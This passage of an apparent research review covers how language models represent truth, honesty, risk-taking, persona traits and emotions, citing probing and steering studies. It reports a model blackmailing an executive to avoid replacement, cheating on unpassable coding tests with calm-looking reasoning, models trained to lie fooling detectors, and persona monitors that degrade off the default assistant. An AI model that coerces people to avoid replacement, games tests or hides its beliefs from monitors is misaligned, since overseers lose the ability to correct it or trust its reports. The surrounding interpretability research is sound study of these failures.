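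They also give a reason to distrust right angles between probes. Ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, including the many along which activations hardly vary. Their alternative weights each dimension using the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}$$

The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if activations vary independently along the two dimensions, with variances of 100 and 1, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83, and the probes give most statements similar scores. Across pairs of domains, the weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary one for 56%. This success is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between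 two probes' scores on the test data. Still, it makes the near-right angle Poulis and colleagues found between bare statements and questions weaker evidence of separate codes than the drop in transfer they also measured at some layers.

### Whether several directions make one code

For uniformity, Herrmann and Levinstein require one decoding scheme, however many directions it uses. A rule that combined five directions, or decoded arithmetic at a later layer than facts, would count as one scheme. The scheme has to work on subjects that weren't used to find it, because its purpose is to read unfamiliar subjects.

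By this test, models come close to a uniform code for simple statements. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one direction in Qwen3 32B using statements about cities and Spanish translations, with their negations. The same direction separated other true and false statements in all 15 models tested, with AUROCs from 0.94 to 1.00, and fine-tuning did not degrade it. (It was less impressive as an alarm. With a threshold that misclassified 1% of the false statements as true, it typically recognised only half of the true ones.)

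There is also a plausible explanation for why such a code would form. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false, so tracking truth helped to predict what came next. The network first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false along a line. If real documents that are reliable about one subject tend to be reliable about others, training on them should similarly favour a code that works across subjects.

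The code is much less uniform across situations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers replayed a role play in which the model comes to describe itself as a god. Readings for general questions stayed roughly stable, but readings for questions about the conversation's topics reversed, so factual answers looked non-factual. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that such a reading does not show that the model has lost track of the truth, since the information may still be there in another form. But anyone who interpreted the readings without knowing about the reversal would conclude that the model believed the opposite of what it did.

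Models therefore do not meet the strict demand for one truth direction in every context, but they meet the practical one when the facts are simple and the setting is ordinary. In other cases, a model can still have beliefs in some sense that researchers do not yet know how to read, as Herrmann and Levinstein concede.

### Knowing the truth and telling it

Honesty is a disposition to say what one believes to be true, so a good code for truth is not enough to make a model honest. An honest speaker can also make many mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee whose linesmen wrongly signal that a player is offside. The referee reports what they signalled, and so is honest but not truthful.

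A uniform code for truth is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty as a trait of character. A model could mark truth differently in geography, arithmetic and law and still be honest, if in each subject it states whatever that subject's code marks as true, even when the user would prefer something else. A model with one perfect code for every subject would be dishonest if it told users what they want to hear.

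Coherence matters more to honesty than a shared format does. If a model accepted "Seven is larger than two" and rejected "Two is smaller than seven", nobody could say which answer was the honest one. To be honest, a model needs reasonably stable beliefs to report, whether or not those beliefs share a format.

The four standards apply to the beliefs that an honest model reports, but they don't transfer neatly to honesty itself, because a tendency to tell the truth is not true or false. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the standards to representations of emotion and finds good evidence of use but no equivalent of accuracy, because an emotion is not true or false either.

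Researchers can test for honesty without locating any of these representations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's *default belief* as the answer its usual assistant persona gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and counts a contradictory answer under other conditions as a lie. Ying and colleagues built their sycophancy test in much the same way, and found that Llama 3.3 70B gave up its original answer in 8.5% of cases, and did so less often when it was more confident. These results describe a fairly honest model with a specific weakness, and that description would hold however the model encodes truth.

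Training for chat may have made that weakness harder to detect. In Ying and colleagues' tests, probes trained on ordinary truths recognised sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. They suggest the change in geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether reversing it would make a model more honest.

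The behavioural test assumes that the usual persona is honest, so it can fail on models trained to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) examined 13 such models, after confirming from their written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors that read activations or output probabilities did well on models prompted to lie, and better on more capable models, but did much worse on the models trained to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning was still right 82% of the time, partly because Cooney had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. A uniform code for truth would be most useful for models like these, because their ordinary answers can't be relied on to show what they believe.

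## Risk-taking, where what a model says and what it does respond to different directions

A model's *self-report*, a statement about its own tendencies, can be wrong even when the model is honest. For example, what it says about whether it takes risks may not match its choices. Self-reports are convenient because a questionnaire takes minutes, while recording what a model does in many situations takes much more work.

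Models' questionnaire answers often fail to predict what they do. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models questionnaires about the Big Five and self-control, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction that studies of people would predict, close to the 50% expected by chance. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had no detectable effect on how often they gave way to a user's opinion. One of the largest models, Qwen3 235B, did better, with 82% of its associations in the direction expected from studies of people, so the gap may narrow in more capable models.

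Some apparent personality profiles come from the questionnaire itself. Many questionnaires mix statements such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the worried statements and disagrees with the calm ones, but a respondent who favours high numbers agrees with both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this to separate a trait $\theta$ from a response bias $b$. If $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, the average answers are

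$$\text{worried statements: } \theta + b \qquad\qquad \text{calm statements: } 2m - \theta + b$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who averages 4 on the worried statements and 2 on the calm ones has an anxiety score of $\theta = 4$ and a bias of $b = 0$. A model that answers 4 to everything has $\theta = 3$ and $b = 1$, which means average anxiety and a strong bias. Across 56 models, bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the differences in Big Five answers, compared with 9 to 16% among people. Five models gave the same number for every statement. The bias was weaker in proprietary models, but the profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 still shifted substantially.

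Gambling tasks can have the same flaw, for instance if option B is always the risky one. Meyer and colleagues found even more bias on measures of risk-taking than on measures of personality. They warn against concluding that models have no dispositions, but their results mean that researchers should establish a stable pattern of behaviour before looking for its realizer. Otherwise they may find the mechanism behind a preference for the letter B instead.

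### Nine ways to build a risk direction

If one disposition produces both a model's self-reports and its choices, a direction that changes one should also change the other. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families, all small by current standards at 7 or 8 billion parameters.

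They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks. In the Columbia Card Task, 32 cards lie face down. Each ordinary card adds points, while a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. The model learns how many loss cards there are and how much is at stake, and decides in advance how many cards to turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money disappears. Here the model decides how many times to pump. The researchers read the probability of every possible answer $k$ and, for the cards, calculated

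$$s = \log\frac{P(k > 16)}{P(k \le 16)}$$

If the probability of turning over more than half the cards rises from 27% to 50%, this score rises by about 1. The balloon score works the same way.

In one of the two questionnaires, DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on a horse race. The other is a Big Five questionnaire that doesn't mention risk. The researchers combined its scores to match the profile of human risk-takers, who tend to be more open and extraverted, and less neurotic, agreeable and conscientious, than other people.

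They built directions in nine ways, mostly by difference in means, from four kinds of source. Some came from contrasting task instructions such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" with instructions to be careful. Others came from the model's own choices, by comparing its activations on boards where it would turn over many cards with those on boards where it would turn over few. The rest came from descriptions of people, either of a risk-taker, such as someone who bets a large sum on a single hand of cards, or of only a Big Five profile.

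The researchers added each direction to the middle layers, then subtracted it, and measured the difference between the two scores. Random directions also change the scores a little, so they used eight of these as controls:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{s(+\alpha) - s(-\alpha)}{\text{standard deviation of the same difference for random directions}}$$

They counted an effect only if it was in the expected direction and more than 3.5 of these units from the random average. In the table, each test combines one method, one model and one task or questionnaire.

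| Source of the direction | Tests where behaviour moved | Median effect on behaviour | Tests where self-report moved | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of people | 0 of 40 | 0.7 (risk-takers), 0.4 (Big Five) | 31 of 40 | 6.6 (risk-takers), 8.9 (Big Five) |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | weak and inconsistent | 1.8 |
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |

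Directions derived from descriptions changed what the models said about themselves but not how they behaved. Even at eight times the usual steering strength, the average effect on behaviour stayed within the range produced by random directions. A few individual tests fell outside that range, some with the opposite of the intended effect. For example, Qwen became more cautious with the cards.

### What the directions that moved behaviour had in common

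The directions built from the models' own choices had the largest effect on behaviour in the task they came from, but kept only 7% of that effect on the other task. One direction built from balloon choices changed the balloon score by 1.63 and the card score by 0.03. If these directions represented a general appetite for risk, they should have affected the other task more.

These directions may represent how good the odds are rather than an attitude to risk. A sensible player turns over more cards when only one of the 32 is a loss card than when ten are. Sorting boards by how many cards the model would turn over may therefore sort them by how favourable they are. If so, adding the direction would make a bad board look like a good one to the model without making the model bolder.

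Only task instructions moved both behaviour and self-report, but an instruction to flip as many cards as possible is also an instruction to choose a large number. The researchers built 12 directions for surface features of this kind and removed them from the steering directions. The task-instruction directions then kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, which was within the range of the random directions, while the directions from the models' own choices kept 74%. A direction built from "Always turn over many cards", which doesn't mention risk, also moved the card score more than one built from "Take maximum risks", which suggests that quantity mattered.

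It is hard to say how much of this is a shortcut. Players in the card game take more risk by turning over more cards, so removing "many cards" from the direction may remove part of the disposition itself. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that such cues may express part of the intended policy. A game in which the risky choice was sometimes a small number would separate risk-taking from a preference for large numbers, just as reversed statements in a questionnaire separate a trait from a tendency to agree.

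The last experiment combined a direction $B$ that moves behaviour with a direction $S$ that moves self-report:

$$v = (1 - \beta)B \pm \beta S$$

The researchers rescaled $v$ to length 1 before using it. If $B$ and $S$ were the same direction, the version of $v$ with the minus sign would be $(1 - 2\beta)B$. Behaviour and self-report would then always move together, and both would reverse once $\beta$ passed 0.5. Instead, the version with the minus sign moved them in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model. With the plus sign, they moved together in 91% of cases. Both figures exclude cases in which $S$ alone did not move the questionnaire score. So someone with access to a model's activations could make it take more risks while reporting caution, and a questionnaire would not reveal the change.

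### No trait, two traits or one that the methods missed

Perhaps these models have no risk-taking trait. Each direction that changed behaviour did so in only one game, which is too narrow for a trait. Without steering, a model's self-reports and choices agreed about as often as they would by chance. On this reading, each model has separate tendencies for playing cards, pumping balloons and answering questionnaires, which people group under the label "risk-taking".

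The evidence fits a general style of self-description plus several narrow gambling habits better than it fits two traits, one for talking about risk and another for taking it. The tendency in self-reports is fairly broad, since directions from Big Five profiles that never mention risk could also change the models' answers to DOSPERT. But there is no comparable breadth in their behaviour.

The models could still have a single trait that the methods missed. A common cause could influence the self-reports and the choices through separate representations, and changing one of those representations would then leave the other unchanged. Similarly, in a latent-variable model where extraversion leads people both to go to parties and to talk to strangers, paying them to go to parties doesn't make them talk to strangers. To change both the self-reports and the choices, the researchers would have had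 to change the common cause.

One result supports this possibility. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the descriptions in the prompt instead of turning them into directions, all four models made riskier choices, though their self-reports shifted much more. In one comparison, the direction built from a description of a thrill-seeker had only 7% as much effect on choices as the description itself, even at eight times the usual strength. So a description of a risk-taker can lead the models to riskier choices in some way that the direction did not capture. This may not involve a trait, however, because a model might simply treat the description as an instruction to take risks.

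For now, the safest description is that these models have a disposition in each game and a broader tendency in how they describe themselves. Two gambling tasks are too few to establish anything broader.

### The same gap in people

In people, too, questionnaire answers about risk-taking are only weakly related to behaviour in gambling tasks. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, including the card task and the balloon task. Self-reports and behavioural tasks had an average correlation of 0.06. The average correlation was 0.08 among the behavioural tasks and 0.20 among the self-reports.

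There was still a general factor of risk preference. The statistical model explained 31% of the variation across all the measures, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. Separate factors covered areas such as health, finance and recreation. The general factor was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between scores taken six months apart. It also extended to everyday risky activities, such as smoking, but explained little or none of the variation in the behavioural tasks.

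Unreliable measurement is only part of the reason. Over the same six months, scores on self-reports correlated with themselves at 0.68 on average, and scores on behavioural tasks at 0.46. With measures this reliable, even a perfect relationship between the two would produce a correlation of only

$$\sqrt{0.68 \times 0.46} \approx 0.56$$

The actual figure, 0.06, is far lower. Frey and colleagues suggest that people work out their preferences on the spot in response to how a task presents its options, so each task measures something different. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures of risk preference, also found behavioural measures much less stable than self-reports. But the gap may depend on the choice of task. *Beyond money* found that the general part of people's risk attitudes predicted their financial choices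 better than the domain-specific parts did.

If card and balloon tasks barely agree in people, who do seem to have a stable risk preference, disagreement between the tasks in a model is weak evidence that the model has no stable risk preference. The choice of measure also matters when researchers look for a trait's physical basis. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* argues that relying on a single behavioural task limits the search for risk preference in the brain, and instead uses factors drawn from many measures.

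But the comparison does not show that models have the trait either. People's self-reports of risk-taking are somewhat credible because they agree with how much those people smoke, drink and gamble. The equivalent for a model would be its behavior in long tasks, such as whether a coding agent backs up files before deleting them, but Kocielnik and colleagues tested only single decisions.

### What a failed search shows

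A search can fail even when a direction exists, for instance because researchers looked in the wrong layer. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, had Gemma 2 9B choose between pairs of gambles 3,000 times. They estimated how strongly it favoured each gamble, then fitted a vector at each layer that predicted these preferences from that layer's activations. Adding these vectors changed the model's choices in other gambles and its ratings of the riskiness of 150 everyday activities, such as bungee jumping. But the steering worked best at layer 39 of 42 for the choices and at layer 8 for the ratings.

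Kocielnik and colleagues steered only the middle layers, so they could have missed an effect on choices that appears near the final layer. Zhu and colleagues do not contradict them, though, because rating bungee jumping as risky is different from saying that one would do it, and a vector fitted at layer 8 is not the same as one fitted at layer 39.

Researchers can also miss a direction because they chose poor examples. When Zhu and colleagues built a vector from lists of words such as "danger" and "safety", it barely affected the model's choices, but vectors fitted to the model's own gambles did change them. Someone who had tried only the word lists might have concluded that Gemma had no steerable attitude to risk. What the model is doing when its activations are recorded may matter too. Kocielnik and colleagues mostly recorded activations for their description directions while the model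 read neutral text, but recorded those for the directions from its own choices at the moment of decision.

The trait might also be encoded non-linearly, or depend on a pattern spread over many directions. All nine methods look for a single direction at each layer, so they could miss either.

When a model has backup mechanisms, removing components one at a time can make each one seem unimportant. Kocielnik and colleagues took the risk-taker directions and removed what they shared with other groups of directions that change self-reports. The risk-taker directions kept 72% of their effect on average when the overlap with one group was removed at a time, but only 7% when the overlap with all the groups was removed together.

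Finally, a search may fail because the trait has no unified representation. This explanation gains support only as the others become less likely, and how much depends on how often the method finds a unified representation when one exists.

### How much a result should change one's mind

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that, before the search, researchers think there is a 50% chance that a model has a single direction for some trait. Their method finds such a direction in 60% of the models that have one. It also reports one in 20% of the models that have none, perhaps because the examples share a style. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives

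$$P(\text{direction} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 33\%$$

The probability rises from 50% to 75% if the search finds a direction and falls to 33% if it doesn't, so a failed search is hardly a refutation.

Researchers can test the method on models whose internal structure they chose. They might train some models to have a trait represented by a single direction, and others to have several unrelated habits that produce similar behaviour. The table shows how the inference would change if the method did well on this test.

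| What the tests show | Finds a real direction | Reports one where there is none | Probability of a direction if found | If nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests yet (assumed rates) | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Method finds most planted directions | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| Method also rejects most sets of unrelated habits | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

Finding planted directions mostly makes a failed search stronger evidence, and rejecting unrelated habits mostly makes a successful search stronger evidence. But if the method found only 25% of the planted directions and still reported one in 20% of the other models, a failed search would barely change the probability, leaving it at 48%.

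Some parts of such a test already exist. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B to make risky economic decisions, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. The trained model consistently described itself as risk-seeking, although nobody had trained it to describe itself. Adding a single vector to the original model produced the same self-descriptions. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly found that training of this kind often amounts to adding one constant vector, which affects behaviour well beyond the training examples.

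So training on choices can change self-reports too, and simple methods can find the vector responsible. But this was an easy test, because Bozoukov and colleagues had restricted what the training could change. In their simplest setup, it could only add a term of the form

$$(a \cdot x)\,b$$

to the output of one layer, where $x$ is the input and training sets the vectors $a$ and $b$. Whatever the input, this term lies along $b$, so the setup guaranteed a single direction at that layer. They also scored only the model's self-descriptions, not its choices.

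Traits that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) notes that the effects of this kind of training weaken when a behaviour appears only after a trigger, and natural traits may well depend on context too. Suppose the method finds 95% of planted directions but only 70% of natural ones, and gives false alarms 20% of the time. If a natural direction had a 50% chance of existing before the search, a failed search would lower that to 27%, compared with 6% if the method found natural directions as reliably as planted ones.

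For a harder test, researchers could train all of a model's weights on varied risky decisions and check that it also takes more risks in unfamiliar games. They could then apply the nine methods to this model and to a second one trained on a separate habit for each game. If the description directions changed behaviour in the model with the broad trait but not in the other, the result of 0 out of 40 would be much stronger evidence against a shared direction in the original models.

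Even then, a model can have a trait without having a direction for it. Suppose a model's behaviour makes it 80% likely that it has a certain trait, and a method with the rates in the middle row of the table finds no direction. Someone who thinks that only half of all models with the trait have a direction for it, and that no model without the trait has one, should lower the probability to 68%. Someone who thinks that a genuine trait always has a direction should lower it to 20%. They agree about the model's behaviour and how well the method works, but a better method wouldn't settle their disagreement because it is about what counts as having a trait.

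## Assertiveness and emotion, where the representation depends on the character and the passage

A line of instructions can make a chat model play a drill sergeant, a nervous clerk or a pirate instead of its usual helpful assistant, and any of these characters can be more or less assertive. Most of the directions described so far came from the default assistant. They would describe a trait of the whole model only if they also worked for the other characters.

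### How to build a persona vector

Researchers often look for such traits with Anthropic's *persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector represents one trait rather than a whole character. Researchers use a description of the trait to write one system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that calls for it and another that forbids it. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), which reuses the method, paired "Respond like a strategic planner" with "Do not plan or outline." The model answers the same questions under both prompts, and a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean internal activations for the two sets of answers, with activations averaged over all the tokens of each answer. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of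 Human-AI Interaction* (2026) used 40 questions per trait and three answers to each.

Runjin Chen and colleagues built vectors for evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, the vectors predicted how training on narrow data would shift a model's personality, and steering could cause or suppress such shifts. *PERSONA* (2026) built similar vectors for the Big Five and found that steering along them also changed replies to new questions, and that stronger steering produced higher trait scores.

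Researchers can therefore use a persona vector both to monitor a model and to change its behaviour. But the answers used to compute the vector come from the default assistant acting on an instruction, so the method can't show whether assertiveness is represented the same way when the model plays another character.

### The same trait in another character

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, repeated the extraction while models played other characters. The vectors, including the one for assertiveness, changed materially with the character. The differences followed a consistent pattern across traits and characters, and they corresponded to differences in how steering changed behaviour and how well probes worked. Monitors built on the default assistant may therefore get worse as a model moves away from it, which is when developers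 would most want them to work.

A monitor could fail in this way even if the characters' vectors for assertiveness share a component. The assistant's vector might combine that component with polite firmness, and a pirate's might combine it with shouting. Similarly, a truth probe trained only on plain statements can fail on negated ones even when the model has a general truth direction.

So a low similarity between vectors is a problem for anyone who uses the default vector, but the characters may still have something in common. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports a related limitation of cosine similarity. When the task was to identify which of 30 personas a dialogue involved, comparing Llama 3.1 8B's activations by cosine similarity reached an AUROC of 0.77, while a linear probe reached 0.97.

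Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for shared structure more directly, though in preferences instead of assertiveness. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000, estimated how strongly it favoured each task, and trained a probe to predict these estimates from its activations. For the default assistant, the probe's predictions for new tasks correlated at 0.87 with the estimated preferences.

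Gilg and colleagues then applied the same probe to other characters, including an evil one whose preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15). A probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences would have ranked the evil character's tasks slightly backwards. Instead, the actual probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with that character's preferences. This is evidence that the two characters share some of the representation, but the probe predicts weakly, accounting for about 6% of the variation. Steering had a much clearer effect. When they pushed one task up along the assistant's direction and the other down, the probability that a character chose the first task averaged 95%, compared with 5% when they reversed the pushes.

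The direction seems to represent how good a task is by the standards of whichever character the model is playing, so it plausibly helps control choices across characters. It would be a poor way to detect harmful intentions, because harmful tasks score below harmless ones when the model plays the assistant and above them when it plays the evil character. The characters also share the direction only partly, since each probe remained biased towards the character whose data it was trained on.

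### One character in many situations

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, varied the situation instead of the character. A trait should lead to different actions in different situations. Agreeableness, for instance, might lead to reassurance in one and compromise in another. For each of the Big Five, they assembled 500 pairs of reactions, where each pair had two reactions to the same situation, one high in the trait and one low. They searched a sparse autoencoder for latents that were active much more often in one kind of reaction than in the other, and kept those that also changed the model's own replies when turned up and down. The model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

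The table shows how many of the 500 reactions activated the chosen latent for each trait, before and after the researchers reworded them thoroughly.

| Trait | High reactions | Low reactions | High, reworded | Low, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 429 | 110 | 446 | 148 |
| Conscientiousness | 347 | 31 | 349 | 20 |
| Neuroticism | 322 | 48 | 252 | 101 |
| Openness | 234 | 102 | 208 | 113 |
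| Agreeableness | 202 | 45 | 224 | 64 |

The latents evidently respond to more than particular words, although rewording cut the gap for neuroticism from 274 to 151. No single latent is likely to represent a whole trait. The agreeableness latent, for example, was inactive on more than half of the agreeable reactions.

Turning the latents up or down also shifted the model's choices in both directions in a separate set of situations, while its replies remained coherent. This effect is broader than what Kocielnik and colleagues found for risk-taking, where a direction from one gambling game hardly affected the other. The comparison is weaker because Zhang and colleagues accepted a latent if it changed the replies to even one of their test questions in the expected way, and because the model was advising a user in the new situations, so a more extraverted score meant that it recommended the outgoing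 option to somebody else.

The result is compatible with the finding that the vectors changed between characters. A trait could have much the same representation in every context where the model acts as the default assistant, and a different one when it plays another character, such as a pirate.

### Having the concept and having the trait

Recommending extraverted behaviour requires some concept of extraversion, and models have detailed concepts of this kind. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) started from 77.4 million ratings that volunteers had given to fictional characters on 385 scales, such as cowardly to brave. Qwen 2.5 7B then acted out both ends of each scale, and the difference between its average activations gave a vector for that scale. Two scales correlate in the human ratings if characters who rate high on one tend to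 rate high on the other. Across all 73,920 pairs of scales, these correlations agreed closely with those between the model's vectors (r = 0.77). The main axes among the vectors were warmth and competence, which psychologists had already found in people's impressions of one another.

Some of this agreement could come from the prompts, which named fictional characters rated especially high or low on the scale. On a smaller set of 220 scales, leaving out the names reduced the agreement from 0.775 to 0.635, which is still far above chance.

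This is good evidence that Qwen has an organised set of trait concepts, but not about Qwen's own character. The model has a vector for being joyful rather than miserable, just as it has one for being brave rather than cowardly, and a novelist who can write both bullies and saints need not resemble either. To be assertive, a model has to do things like hold a sound position under pressure and point out a flaw in the user's plan, in many situations and without a prompt telling it to. It doesn't strictly need the concept of assertiveness to do this. Small children can be assertive before they understand the word, and the chess program in Dennett's example brought its queen out early without explicitly representing that it should.

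Even a successful intervention on a concept may have limited effects. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, gave models 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and asked which of the Big Five traits each belonged to. In Llama 3 8B, they raised the activity of neurons selective for one trait and lowered that of neurons selective for another. For some traits, a probe's reading then switched to the intended trait in more than 80% of trials. The model's own label switched in roughly half at best, and sometimes it switched to an untargeted third trait. These effects were limited even though the intervention was large, using the top 30% of neurons. The output was also only a label, and mislabeling "is talkative" as conscientiousness shows a confused concept but doesn't make the model itself less talkative.

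Probes could identify the trait early, about a fifth of the way through the layers, whereas *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between personas only in the final third. The two studies seem to have measured different things, the first how soon a probe can extract the trait and the second where the activations differ most. Harada and Hamada instead attribute the discrepancy to the difference between recognising a trait and expressing it. That seems less likely, because the models that Cintas and colleagues studied were also only reading statements.

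A model's default behaviour is better evidence of whether it has a trait than either of these. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models with persona vectors, found that the traits models show without steering reflect their training. Among 17 traits relevant to a clinician, the ones that came naturally were the ones experts thought desirable, with one exception.

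### 171 emotion vectors

Emotions raise the question of how long a state lasts, which is less prominent with trait vectors. Someone can feel calm for a minute, be in a calm mood all afternoon, or have a calm temperament for life. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They chose 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "desperate" and "brooding". For each one, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, under instructions not to use the word or a direct synonym. If $\bar h_e$ is the average activation over the stories for emotion $e$, counting from the 50th token of each story, the emotion's vector is

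$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}$$

The researchers subtracted the average over all the emotions, which removes what the texts have in common because they are stories. They also removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral dialogues.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as vocabulary. In a user's message about taking Tylenol for back pain, raising only the dose to dangerous levels made the "afraid" vector more active. The vectors also affect Claude's choices. In comparisons among 64 activities, adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's Elo rating by 212 points on average. The "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points. By the usual Elo formula, a 212-point gain means that an activity previously chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time.

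The largest effects came from a test of blackmail. Claude played an email assistant that learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. (The final version too often recognised the scenario as a test.) The researchers added vectors for "desperate" or "calm" to the model's activations, scaled to 5% of an activation's typical length. Adding "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, adding "calm" lowered it to zero, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. In coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it.

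Some of the cheating under the "desperate" vector came with orderly, unemotional reasoning. A reader of such a transcript would probably call Claude calm, which is correct if calmness is only a matter of tone. If calmness also includes not cutting corners under pressure, the tone is misleading, and the reader would have to examine the activations or read the code carefully to notice.

### What "locally scoped" means

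Sofroniew and colleagues describe the emotion vectors as "locally scoped", meaning that they represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text rather than continuously tracking one character. In a conversation with a wildly excited user, the "calm" vector was inactive on the user's exclamations but active on the last token before Claude's measured reply and on the reply itself. Across a set of such prompts, readings at that last token correlated at 0.87 with the emotion in Claude's reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) explains that when Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end.

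A "local" representation can still reflect context from earlier in the passage. In one experiment, a user said that a marriage had been going either really well or really badly, then described plans for an anniversary party in identical words. While Claude read about the party, the activation of the "happy" vector in the later layers still differed between the two versions.

The vectors are not specific to Claude either. The researchers built separate vectors for the emotions of the person speaking and of the other person in the conversation. The two kinds were nearly at right angles to each other, but each was almost the same whether the speaker was the human or the assistant. Replacing the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2" also made little difference. The researchers therefore found a representation of "the speaker is calm" but no separate one of "Claude is calm".

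### The search for a lasting emotional state

People's emotions often persist after the events that cause them, so a person who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for similar persistence in Claude by searching for a probe that would detect a speaker's emotion at every token, even where the text was unrelated to that emotion.

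In each generated dialogue, an introduction described a character's emotional state. The character then expressed the emotion, hid it, talked about a neutral topic, wrote a story or discussed other people. The probe chose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On dialogues held back from training, the probe was right 71% of the time when the character expressed the emotion, 76% when the character hid it, 76% when the character wrote a story and 83% when the character discussed other people. It was right only 39% of the time when the character talked about a neutral topic, which is arguably the condition most like staying sad through an unrelated task.

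Despite these scores, the researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. When they ran it over a large collection of ordinary documents, its readings were very low, and the passages that scored highest had little discernible emotional content. They therefore did not find a linear representation of a particular character's emotion that stays active throughout and can be recognised outside the training data. They leave open that such a state exists in a non-linear form, or that Claude reconstructs it when needed from its *keys and values*, the vectors that a transformer stores for every earlier token so that attention can look them up.

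Beckmann and Butlin have some preliminary evidence for reconstruction of this kind, though for a whole persona instead of an emotion. They used a direction from *The Assistant Axis*, in which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models play 275 roles and found that the resulting activations differed mainly in how closely the role resembled the default assistant. Beckmann and Butlin took a long conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into a persona that claims to be conscious. They shifted only the stored keys and values for the model's own earlier replies, by about 15% towards the assistant, and then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a ghost in the machine every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. So this model kept up its character at least partly by attending to its own earlier states. A mood could persist in the same way, without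 any activation that stays high from one token to the next.

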